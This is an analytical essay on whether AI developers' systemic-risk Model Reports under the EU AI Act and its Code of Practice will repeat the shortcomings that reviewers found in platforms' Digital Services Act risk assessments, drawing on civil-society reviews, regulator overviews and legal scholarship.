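# Will AI providers' systemic-risk assessments repeat the failings of the first Digital Services Act reports?

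## The two duties and the documents they produce

Two European Union laws require technology companies to assess the dangers their products pose to society. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on online services, places this duty on the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind used in chatbots and coding assistants. Both laws call these dangers "systemic risks", and the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies directly under both.

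The platforms' duty is two years older than the AI developers', and the first reports published under it disappointed outside readers. Two advocacy organisations, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), criticised, among other things, a lack of data on whether the platforms' countermeasures worked. Some observers now expect the AI developers' reports to repeat those reports' failings. Whether they are right depends partly on what each law requires a company to write and for whom, and partly on which of several different predictions they are making.

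### The platform cycle

Under the DSA, the Commission designates a service as a very large platform or search engine once it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the special duties start four months later. The Commission designated the first group on 25 April 2023, and their first risk assessments were due by 25 August of that year (Jóźwiak, 2024, *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*).

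Article 34 of the DSA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires companies to assess systemic risks arising from the design of their services, how those services function and how people use them. They must do this at least once a year, and also before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Their assessments must consider severity and probability and be "specific to their services".

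The DSA does not define "systemic risk". According to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) at the European University Institute, Article 34 lists four areas that every assessment must cover: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression; effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and a final group covering gender-based violence, public health, well-being and the protection of minors. Companies must also consider how their design choices, such as recommendation algorithms, contribute to these risks. Some items on the list are fairly well defined, because other laws determine which content is illegal, but "civic discourse" has no agreed measure, so a company must decide what would count as a worsening before it can report one.

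Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it found. The Commission may publish guidelines on particular risks, though by November 2024 it had done so only for elections. Under Article 37, an independent organisation audits the company at least once a year. If the auditor's verdict is anything other than "positive", the company has a month to write a further report on how it has dealt with the recommendations.

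Under Article 42, the company must send each report, as soon as it is complete, to the Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the company is established. It must publish the report within three months of receiving the audit, but may redact some kinds of sensitive information from the public version. For the first group, publication was due in late November 2024, fifteen months after the first assessments.

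Because of the delay, a platform's first published report could be its second attempt, so a thin report can't automatically be excused as a first try. According to the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, the first 19 services had to compile an assessment in August or September 2023 but had to publish only the assessment for 2024, the year of the first audit. The Commission merely encouraged companies to release the 2023 versions as well. In a later version of the guidance, the Commission worded this differently, saying that the published reports should cover the assessment cycle that the company completed before the auditor submitted its report.

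The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, must also publish a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks, with good practices for reducing them. Jóźwiak expected the first by February 2025; it came out later that year. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures (2026)*, a critique of that overview, argues that the Board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically and draw on analyses by academics and civil society groups. If the overview mostly repeats what the companies wrote, their framing of the risks becomes the official one.

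The Commission began using its powers before the reports were published. By Jóźwiak's count, by November 2024 it had sent formal requests for information to all but one of the platforms in the first group. It had also opened seven sets of proceedings, against X, TikTok (twice), AliExpress, Meta (twice) and Temu, all of which concerned the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

### The AI cycle

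The AI Act's duty applies to models, whereas the DSA's applies to services. Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and lets the Commission add others of equivalent capability or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Training compute only approximates what a model can do, but a developer can count it before anyone tests the model. The developer, whom the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission when a model meets the high-impact condition.

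Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), which CMPF quotes in full, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be a risk that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning that it can spread from the model to the many products other firms build on it. CMPF calls these terms precise and technical. That is fair of the first condition, since a laboratory can at least try to test a model's capabilities, but "society as a whole" is as open-ended as anything in the DSA's list.

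Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and secure the models against theft and tampering. It does not require a risk report like those DSA platforms publish each year. The documents discussed here come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 under Article 56. A provider may sign and follow the Code, or show by other means that it meets its duties.

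The Code has modest legal standing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a binding act. Its preamble states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a company cannot claim that the law presumes it compliant just because it follows one. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and the Commission must publish that assessment.

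The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes two main documents that a provider must produce if it signs the Code's chapter on safety and security. The first, the Safety and Security Framework, states how the company handles systemic risk in general: when it will test a model during development, which tiers of risk it recognises, what it will do at each tier, and who inside the company is responsible. The tiers are part of its acceptance criteria, the conditions under which it judges a risk acceptable, and at least one tier must be higher than any its models have reached. The company must also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model's launch. It must then send an unredacted copy within five business days to the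 AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and review the Framework at least once a year.

The Model Report records how the provider applied that Framework to a particular model, and the results. Before launch, the provider identifies the risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The provider must give the report to the AI Office before release and update it when the risks change, for instance because people have begun to use the model in a way that undermines the original reasoning. The report is a different document from the system card, the account of capabilities and safety tests that many developers already publish at release.

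| | Platform report (DSA) | Model Report (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Provider of a very large platform or search engine | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk that has signed the Code |
| When | Every year, and before critical new functions | Before release, with later updates |
| For whom | The Commission and a national regulator, then the public | The AI Office |
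| What the public gets | The assessment, mitigation and audit reports, with redactions | A summary, where needed to reduce risk; none for models that count as "similarly safe or safer" |

The AI Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date. Models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, to give providers and the AI Office time to work out what compliance required. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and that it can fine a company solely for refusing a request for information. The omnibus of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring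 or policing, but did not change these dates.

Both laws can also apply to a single product. A search engine with a built-in chatbot can fall under the DSA while the model behind the chatbot falls under the AI Act. For such systems, the omnibus's preamble makes the DSA's assessment and audit the "first point of entry". DSA enforcers may ask the AI Office for its opinion, but authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. They therefore can't automatically use what a company discloses in its Model Report to make up for a vague platform report.

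### Three tests for a compliance document

The usual complaint about the platform reports is that they are compliance documents, which companies write mainly to show that they have performed a legal duty, regardless of how much the reports reveal about the risk. Motive is hard to observe from outside, so it helps to ask whether a passage could appear unchanged in another firm's report, whether a different finding would have changed a decision, and whether a reader can check the claim.

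An AI developer might write, "We take the risk of cyber misuse very seriously and have adopted robust, multi-layered safeguards, which our expert teams review on a regular basis." This invented sentence is boilerplate, meaning text that can be reused without becoming false. Any AI developer could print it this year or next, and so could any social network if it replaced "cyber misuse" with "hate speech". The sentence also contains no finding that could have come out differently and led the company to act otherwise. Readers cannot check it because "robust" and "regular" are compatible with almost any set of facts.

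A second invented sentence might read, "With its safeguards switched off, the model broke into 9 of the 40 test networks we built; our limit for general release was 6, so we offer the autonomous mode only to vetted customers, and an outside laboratory holds the networks and the logs." This would be false in another firm's report. If the model had broken into only 5 networks, the firm would have released the autonomous mode to everyone. A sceptic with access to the laboratory could run the test again.

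Real passages often pass one test and fail another. "The model scored 71% on a cyber-security benchmark, up from 58%" is specific to one model, and someone else can repeat the measurement, but if no score would have delayed the release, the result had no effect on the decision. A report can contain many such numbers. "The model stayed below our internal threshold, so we proceeded" describes a decision that depended on a result, but any firm could have written it, and readers can't check it without the threshold and the result.

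A sentence can pass all three tests and still describe a bad decision. For example, a limit of 6 networks may be far too generous. A page of legal definitions fails the tests, but that does no harm. The result of the third test also depends on the reader, because the AI Office can demand the logs and a journalist reading a published summary cannot.

Article 34 of the DSA already comes close to the first test by requiring an assessment "specific to their services", so boilerplate in a platform's report is arguably a legal defect as well as poor writing. The Code comes close to the second. A signatory must write down its acceptance criteria and may proceed only if the model meets them, so there should be some result that would have stopped it. The DSA doesn't require platforms to set such criteria.

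### Three forecasts

The prediction that AI reports will repeat the platforms' failings contains at least three separate claims. Few authors state them together, and the division here is a reconstruction, drawn largely from arguments about platforms.

One claim is that readers will learn little about the risk from the reports. Days before the platform reports appeared, Jóźwiak wrote that observers worried they would be "overly general or formalistic" and leave researchers with nothing to analyse. Reading the reports, with the first and third tests as guides, settles whether this is true. Anyone can read the platform reports, but the full text of the AI model reports goes to the AI Office, and outsiders may have to judge from summaries.

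A second claim is that companies may follow every step of the procedure and then do what they would have done anyway. This can happen even when a report is informative, since a company can describe a danger frankly and still release the product. Jóźwiak mentions a related worry, that platforms would examine only the risks that don't affect their business models. Most of the evidence on whether the procedure changes what companies do is outside the reports, in launches that companies delayed and features that they withdrew or restricted.

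The duty to assess risk can have effects even where the written assessments are poor. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok because it had launched TikTok Lite, an app with a programme that rewarded users, in France and Spain without first assessing the risk that the app would encourage addictive behaviour. TikTok undertook to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU and not to launch a similar one, and the Commission made the commitment binding. TikTok made this change months before the law required any platform to publish a report, because the regulator had asked for an assessment that TikTok had not made. Evidence that the reports are empty therefore does not by itself show that the law achieves nothing.

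The last claim is that the reports will not get better over time. Jóźwiak gives one reason to believe this about platforms. She argues that the companies had a "first mover advantage" because they interpreted the DSA's broad categories before anyone else did, and so set the benchmark for judging later reports. Liberties and EPD are more hopeful. They accept that the lack of a template may have brought out risks in the first round that a rigid form would have missed, and they think the Commission has now seen enough reports to prescribe a structure and specify the data it wants.

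Only a series of reports can decide between these views, and the series for AI models has barely started. As of October 2026, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for two months, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. A thin Model Report from this period would support the first forecast. It would be very weak evidence for the third, because the provider would have written it before the AI Office had penalised anyone for a bad report.

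## What the first three rounds of platform reports contained

The first platforms to come under the DSA assessed their systemic risks in 2023, 2024 and 2025. They published the reports in two batches, in late 2024 and late 2025. The first batch contained reports from different years. Reviewers cite TikTok's and X's reports from 2023 but Meta's from 2024, so the earliest comparisons are often between one company's first assessment and another's second.

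### Who read the reports

*Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* (Broughton Micova, 2024) was one of the earliest assessments of the reports, appearing on 6 December 2024, about a week after they were published. Broughton Micova, an academic who also works with the Brussels think tank CERRE, had already proposed benchmarks for how well a platform should control terrorist content. She searched the reports for evidence on whether companies met them, such as how they handled borderline posts and how far they relied on outside suppliers. She found "some grains of information" but concluded that "overall they do not tell us much", partly because they are "compliance documents", in which companies aim to show that they are doing their best.

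Two reviews followed in March 2025. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) covered Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and looked for both gaps and practices worth copying. *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025), written for Liberties and EPD, covered reports on the same six services but only examined elections and public debate. In May, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) covered all 19 services that had published reports, along with their audits, and focused on product design and measurement.

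Later reviews could assess whether anything had changed. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), also by Liberties and EPD, covered elections again, added LinkedIn and graded each company's latest report. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), examined how Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube had treated fundamental rights across all three rounds.

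These reviews agree closely, but they are not fully independent. For example, the Coordination Group's analysis drew on ECNL's reading of the first round. Most of the reviewers are advocacy groups, and nearly all of them chose the big social networks, although most of the 25 listed services are of other kinds, such as shops, app stores and pornography sites. None of the reviewers used the companies' internal data, so they could judge what a company had written but rarely whether it was true.

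### What was wrong with them

The most common complaint is that companies left their own products out of the analysis. Article 34 refers to design, but the companies mostly attributed risk to users who break the rules, and seldom to recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees next. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group cited an example from X's 2023 report. X wrote that "heavy usage of social media may lead to increased risk for depression", anxiety, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The countermeasure it cited was a policy forbidding users to promote suicide or self-harm, which removes certain posts but does very little to reduce heavy usage.

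Snap, the company behind Snapchat, devoted seven pages of its 2023 report to physical and mental well-being. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, those pages deal largely with content. Snap did not consider whether disappearing messages, or a feature that suggested adults to minors as contacts, might add to the risk.

A company that looks only for forbidden posts will miss the harm that permitted posts can do in sequence. The Coordination Group describes a study that simulated a 13-year-old in Ireland watching videos about eating disorders on YouTube for the first time. Nearly three in four of the videos YouTube then suggested were about eating disorders or weight loss. Many such videos break no rule, and a user could watch any one of them without much effect, but YouTube's software chooses the sequence.

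Companies also gave readers little way to tell whether their countermeasures worked. TikTok's 2025 report gave the number of posts it had removed on its own initiative as evidence that it was limiting illegal content. According to ECNL, TikTok called the rate of such removals "a positive indicator of the efficacy" of its moderation. A count of removals can't support that claim without an estimate of the total amount of illegal content, which TikTok did not give. Removing nine million illegal videos, for example, would be a good result if there were ten million in total but a poor one if there were fifty million. TikTok also did not show how many of the removals were mistakes.

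X inferred an accuracy of roughly 99% from user appeals. Between July 2024 and June 2025, users appealed against about 2% of the labels X uses to restrict a post's reach, and X reversed its decision in 1% of those appeals. Out of 100,000 labelled posts, that would mean 2,000 appeals and 20 reversals, and nobody would have re-examined the other 98,000. ECNL adds that the figure covers only one label, but X used it to support a claim about illegal content in general.

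Platforms often published better numbers in the separate transparency reports that the DSA also requires. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation and reversed 247,357 of the decisions, slightly more than half. TikTok reinstated about 1.3 million items after some 3 million complaints, while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. ECNL found no real discussion of these figures in the risk assessments. A risk assessment would have been the natural place to explain that TikTok's reinstatement and accuracy figures can both be true, since people tend to appeal when they think a decision is wrong and most removals go unchallenged.

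TikTok may have omitted an unfavourable internal judgement from its first report. The report listed a tool that lets minors and parents limit daily screen time, but did not assess whether it reduced overuse. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, documents released in American litigation show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to have little impact.

The reports often describe policies the company already had instead of presenting findings. In explaining how Facebook was addressing risks to elections and civic debate, Meta cited, among other measures, a civil rights training course that most full-time employees must take. Reich and Calabrese judged that much of Facebook's report formalised existing practice. They also found the Facebook and Instagram reports nearly identical, although Instagram's users are younger and its risks come more from images and celebrities.

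ECNL's quotations show how much text was still duplicated in 2025. In both reports Meta listed ways its moderation can go wrong, including "over-enforcement of non-policy-violating content" and the "language/dialect limitations" of its reviewers. The two boilerplate passages are the same except for the name of the service and an apostrophe. Meta did not state how often any of these problems had occurred that year.

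Comparing companies is no easier, because each used its own method. Google worked from 40 "risk statements", Amazon from four broad categories, and Facebook derived 122 risks from 19 "problem areas". In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Ann-Kathrin Watolla of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin compared the rating scales for social media. For severity, Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five, while Google used no scale.

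Meta and X numbered their risk tiers in opposite directions. Meta put child sexual abuse material on Facebook at tier 5 before countermeasures and tier 2 after them, so a lower number means less risk. On X's scale, Tier 1 contains the worst remaining risks. Neither company gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the scoring. X, for instance, said that risk depends on probability and severity but disclosed no threshold for any tier.

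Redaction is the complaint with the least evidence. *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024) listed it among the questions raised by the first publications. The closest these reviews come to an example is X's first report, which Reich and Calabrese praised for including numerical data, though they noted that watchdogs had no access to the figures. They also understood the public reports to be "very close to what was shared with the European Commission". If they are right, redaction explains little of why the reports were thin, and officials who read the full versions learned little more than the public did.

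### TikTok's report and the Romanian election

Romania's presidential election allows a rough check of TikTok's 2023 assessment of election risks. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been far behind in most polls, won the first round after campaigning largely on TikTok. Romania's president then declassified intelligence documents alleging that a coordinated network of accounts and paid influencers had promoted Georgescu on the platform, and on 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. The first batch of risk reports came out in the week after the first round, so the public could read TikTok's assessment during the dispute.

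Reich and Calabrese examined that assessment. TikTok had placed elections and civic debate in Tier 1, its highest priority, but described the impact as only moderate. It identified disinformation as the only risk to elections. Elsewhere it did cover "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", meaning groups of accounts that hide the fact that they work together. The measures it listed against this were monitoring threats on other platforms, using internal detection signals and manually investigating user reports. It did not recognise the role of influencers in political campaigns. To address political advertising, which it prohibits, TikTok relied mainly on fact-checking and labels.

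TikTok had therefore foreseen one of the two methods that the Romanian documents later described and overlooked the other. Readers could not tell whether TikTok was good enough at detecting the method it had foreseen, because the report gave little information about how well any of the measures worked.

The Romanian case is limited evidence because a better report might have changed nothing. No assessment from 2023 could have predicted a particular candidate, and the number of votes the campaign moved is disputed.

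TikTok's 2025 report is a fairer test because the company wrote it after the annulment of Romania's vote. Others had drawn lessons quickly. Democracy Reporting International lists that vote among those that informed the response to Germany's election in February 2025. According to *From First to Second Iteration*, TikTok's new report describes the recommender system more clearly and acknowledges that content can spread dangerously fast. But it contains no negative findings and no empirical study, and its treatment of influencers in political campaigns is still underdeveloped.

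### What reviewers gave companies credit for

Critics also praised parts of the reports. The Knight-Georgetown Institute called the first round "an important step forward", since no law had previously required these companies to state publicly how their services might harm European society. The Coordination Group noted that commentators and a senior Commission official had described the process as a learning exercise, and it set out practices that other companies should adopt. It praised the uniform tables in TikTok's report, the research that X and TikTok cited and linked, and Meta's rubric for counting how many people a risk had reached. Reich and Calabrese called the structure of X's report "refreshingly clear" and credited X with at least giving reasons for its choices, though they doubted the quality of some of the supporting studies.

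A few passages also disclosed useful information. Google listed "the risk that YouTube stimulates behavioural addictions in children" and described design measures to address it, such as turning off autoplay for supervised accounts. Meta wrote that it limits how much shares and comments affect the reach of posts on sensitive topics. That amounts to an admission that those signals can spread problematic material, which researchers and regulators can ask about.

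Sources disagree on whether this counts as new information. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the first round provided none on platform risks or on the effectiveness of countermeasures. The two views can be reconciled because companies disclosed judgements about their services, and occasionally how a feature works, but hardly any measurements. Google, for example, never showed whether YouTube's autoplay change reduced compulsive viewing.

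The European Commission wrote in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution of 26 November 2025* (2026) that the risk assessments "clearly lead to improvements". It gave no example there, but added that it could use its enforcement powers where an assessment was not diligent. Broughton Micova gives examples of changes that followed audits, such as LinkedIn's promise to remove obstacles to user complaints, but these concerned DSA duties other than risk assessment.

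Some companies also weakened measures they had reported. X listed its blocking feature as a protection against gender-based violence, then changed it in 2024 so that blocked accounts could again see a user's public posts. In its 2024 reports, Meta described closer work with LGBTQIA+ groups on hate speech, then loosened its hate speech policy in January 2025. The Coordination Group asked the companies to restore both measures or, failing that, to provide the assessments that had shown them to be unnecessary. If the companies made such assessments, they had not published them.

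### What repetition changed

The reports' presentation improved over the three rounds. Most of the first-round reports ECNL read had no section on fundamental rights, but by the third round every platform except YouTube had one. Companies also acknowledged more often that countermeasures can do harm, for instance when automated moderation deletes lawful speech. But ECNL saw no "meaningful improvement" in content. In 2025, TikTok gave fundamental rights as a whole a single residual risk rating of "Medium". It named the five rights it considered most relevant but did not explain how it had chosen them or which was most at risk.

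*From First to Second Iteration* graded the latest reports on four benchmarks, using a five-step scale from "very weak" to "very strong". No company got above "limited", the middle grade.

| Company | Design as a cause of risk | Breadth of civic debate covered | Whether outsiders can judge mitigation | Openness about teams and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
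| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

Mitigation received the worst grades, with every company rated weak or worse because none disclosed baseline figures or measurable outcomes. The grades do not measure progress, because Liberties and EPD did not score the earlier reports on the same scale and wrote only that the first batch "fared badly across all four benchmarks". Liberties announced the findings on its website under a harsher headline, Arning's *Latest DSA Risk Assessment Reports Are 'Copy & Paste'*. In the paper itself, Liberties and EPD found a few real differences, including X's clearer acknowledgement that people may censor themselves or see only one side of an argument.

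A narrower review gives better evidence of report text staying the same while a product changes. What To Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* examined how seven platforms assessed the risks of paying people for their posts. It found the third-round reports inadequate, like the earlier ones, even though the platforms had launched or withdrawn several payment features and safeguards during the year.

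Outside criticism also seems to have had little effect. ECNL found no response in the reports to research that Amnesty, the Panoptykon Foundation, and Liberties and EPD had published during the assessment periods. Under the DSA's preamble, companies should use the best available information and test their assumptions with the people affected.

The first three rounds showed little substantive progress, which supports the forecast that reports of this kind do not improve with time. But companies could respond to public criticism only in the 2025 round, because they had prepared their 2023 and 2024 assessments before publishing any. The first official overview appeared on 18 November 2025, too late to shape the 2025 reports. The 2026 assessments are the first that companies could write with access to both their critics' reviews and a regulator's published summary.

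### The regulators' overview

That summary gave them little useful information. The European Board for Digital Services arranged the risks under the DSA's four headings, in the same order, and declined to highlight good practices or evaluate anyone's compliance. Watolla calls the result a "descriptive compilation". She says the Board did not examine which risks occur more often or how they vary between countries. It listed countermeasures without considering whether they were effective. It discussed false information during crises at length but omitted the crisis protocols that LinkedIn, TikTok and X had described. Readers also could not trace specific claims to their sources.

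Watolla's criticism that the Board considered only risks that had already materialised is mistaken. In the sentence she cites, the Board wrote that its report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". The report's weakness is closer to the one ECNL found in Meta's reports, which listed what could go wrong but included little about what had gone wrong.

Liberties and EPD worried that companies could take the Board's restraint as a sign that better procedure would be enough. The overview may also have given people unwarranted reassurance. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms* reported in its headline that the Commission considered the platforms' management of the risks "generally effective", although the Board had explicitly said it was making no such evaluation.

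The second overview, from the European Board for Digital Services (2026), appeared on 1 July 2026 and covered reports on 25 services. It again named no best practices and stated that nothing in it should serve as guidance on Articles 34 and 35. It went further than the first by sorting countermeasures by type of service, so that a marketplace can compare itself with other marketplaces, and by stating that business models built on maximising engagement may lead companies to make design choices that aggravate risk. Many of its claims still rest on "some CSOs" (civil society organisations) or "nearly all providers".

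The European Board for Digital Services reprinted short extracts of varying quality from the 2025 reports. Booking.com wrote that "ill-intended users may seek to use" its platform to promote illegal products and services, a statement that would apply to almost any website. Temu, the Chinese-founded marketplace, wrote that some of its traders outside the EU may not know European product-safety law and may therefore list goods that break it. This risk is specific to Temu's business and suggests a remedy, though neither extract includes figures.

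### Why the reports came out this way

Reviewers offer several explanations, and no single remedy would address them all. One is that the DSA never defines systemic risk, so a company can write its own definition and choose one that requires little of it. According to Watolla, very few companies supplied a definition, and those that did stayed close to the law's wording. X was an exception. It described many of the dangers on its service as extensions of "offline risks" and stressed that bad actors may stay a step ahead.

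Another explanation is that nobody had told the companies what a good assessment looks like. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the reports lack uniformity because the Commission had not issued formal guidance, and doubts that platforms could agree on comparable measures by themselves. In 2023, Broughton Micova and Andrea Calef had argued that someone must establish what "good" means for each risk. The lack of guidance accounts well for the clashing scales and categories. ECNL thinks further rounds are unlikely to improve unless the Commission specifies the data it expects.

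Poor access to data explains why thin reports go unchallenged, but not why they are thin, since the companies writing them hold the data. The DSA gives researchers a right to request platform data, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute wants the Commission to make that right work. ECNL is more doubtful, noting that few civil society organisations have the skills to analyse such data and that platforms often delay or refuse requests.

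The remaining explanation is legal caution. Sullivan (2025), in *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement*, pointed to risk-averse legal departments, and Tech Policy Press's *What to Do with the Long-Awaited DSA Systemic Risk Assessments* described the assessments as "mainly a compliance exercise with heavy penalties at stake". A company that records how much harm its design causes gives evidence to the authority that can fine it.

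No reviewer has tested these explanations against each other, but the reports suggest that missing guidance was not the only cause. If it had been, companies would have reported the measurements they already had, in whatever format they liked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that Snap and Instagram already survey their users about such experiences, and it recommends that assessments draw on the experiments that platforms run on their own designs. YouTube had already published the number of moderation decisions it reversed on appeal. A clearer definition or a fixed template might have forced YouTube to include that number in its risk assessment, but it could have done so without either.

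## The argument that AI model reports will go the same way

Thin platform reports are a reason to expect thin AI reports only if whatever made them thin also applies to AI developers. The case that it does has five steps:

1. The law names a broad risk but does not specify how to measure it.
2. The company therefore writes its own definitions and decides how much risk is acceptable.
3. Authorities can use what the company writes against it, so its lawyers prefer descriptions of procedure to findings.
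4. The supervisor judges the company by the company's own criteria.
5. The cheapest report that will satisfy the supervisor is therefore a general one.

Legal scholars and commentators have argued for most of these steps, but usually to support other conclusions. The full argument is a reconstruction, and none of these writers has used it to predict what Model Reports will contain.

Martino Lena (2026) came closest to a full forecast in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, published in November 2026, three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. She wrote that a provider can meet the Code's requirements "while disclosing little", and that a provider that discloses a great deal does so by choice.

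Others share part of the worry. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, expected the law to "default to technical compliance measures" because it treats systemic risk as a property of the model and neglects the institutions and conditions that determine whether harm occurs. She did not mention the platforms. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024), in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, did treat the DSA as a precedent, but they feared that the Commission, a political body, could use vaguely defined risks to restrict lawful speech. That could happen only if the duty to manage risk had real influence over companies, so their concern is almost the opposite of the worry that the duty will become an empty formality.

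### Broad risks and self-written definitions

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk does not settle the first step. Lawmakers added the concept late in the negotiations, after the release of ChatGPT, when they had little agreement on what harm such models might do. In Carey's view, the term is a placeholder for what they did not know. The threshold of 10^25 operations determines which models fall under the duty, about 25 in 2025, but not which harms their providers should look for. He says the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty, making it a stable part of how the law works.

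Carey gives an example from EU fisheries law, where rules on the mesh size of fishing nets rested on the scientific view that stocks would survive if small fish escaped. Experts later questioned this, because catching the large fish leaves a poorer genetic stock to breed. But lawmakers at least had a scientific consensus to adopt at the time. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, describes the safety benchmarks for general-purpose AI models as still in development, so providers may have to devise their own measures before they can report any measurements.

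If the law does not settle what the risk is, someone else must. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) report the legal scholar Rachel Griffin's view that turning the DSA's broad concepts into concrete measures involves value judgements and power struggles among regulators, platforms, civil society and experts. On this view, a company has to decide what a healthy public debate would look like before it can assess how much it harms "civic discourse", and people disagree about that for political reasons. Because the company writes the assessment, everyone else has to argue against its answer.

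Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, turns this into a constitutional objection to both laws. The EU's Court of Justice has reserved certain choices for the legislature, such as what powers coast guards should have to restrict the liberty of people they intercept at sea. Palumbo argues that companies and the Commission also make political choices when they decide what public security requires and which rights may give way to it. This objection concerns legitimacy, so it would stand even if every report were excellent. But it also bears on the reports' quality, because a company that has to make a political decision in a compliance document has good reason to present it as technical or keep it vague.

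Martino Lena finds similar choices throughout model testing. By her account, the Code specifies the stages of development at which a provider must disclose something, but lets the provider decide what is relevant and how to describe it. A provider that decides when to stop testing, or what makes an evaluation conclusive, is also deciding what "safe" means, and it doesn't have to identify that decision as a judgement.

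Companies have the same latitude in their internal organisation. The Code requires a signatory to define and allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published fifteen months after the Code, interprets this requirement and offers a detailed checklist. A checklist makes companies easier to compare, but a company could tick every item without revealing whether the person responsible for risk has ever delayed a launch.

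### Legal caution, supervision and cost

The part of the argument about lawyers comes from people who wrote about platforms. Sullivan blamed risk-averse legal departments for the character of the first reports, and Tech Policy Press pointed to the heavy penalties at stake. Applying this to AI developers is a plausible extrapolation. A provider gives the AI Office far more to build a case on if it writes that its safeguards failed in one attempt out of twelve than if it writes only that it tests them regularly.

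Martino Lena writes that the AI Office is "enforcing against definitions it has little power over". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives a legal reason. The AI Act grants a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow harmonised standards (technical standards officially published by the EU), and none yet exists for general-purpose models. The Code is the most detailed text available to the AI Office, and it relies on acceptance criteria that the provider wrote.

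The final step, about cost, cannot be clearly attributed to anyone. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes the situation in which it would arise, where a compliance team preparing an AI developer's first Model Report has to choose between a package made for Europe alone and one that regulators elsewhere could also accept. Christoph wants the second to be cheaper, so that other countries adopt European documentation. But those savings come from a common format, and companies can report very different results in the same format, as they do with balance sheets. The pessimistic conclusion therefore needs a further assumption that the cost argument doesn't support, which is that the supervisor will accept a report with no distinctive results.

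### Older research on rules that make firms plan

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described laws of this type in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), long before the EU passed either of these. Such laws require a firm to study its own hazards and plan against them, rather than telling it what equipment to use or what result to achieve. Food-safety law, for example, often requires a processor to identify where contamination could enter and plan how to control it. Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach suits industries in which firms differ too much for a single rule and the government cannot easily measure results. Both conditions fit platforms and AI models fairly well. But a regulator who cannot measure results will also struggle to tell a good plan from a merely plausible one.

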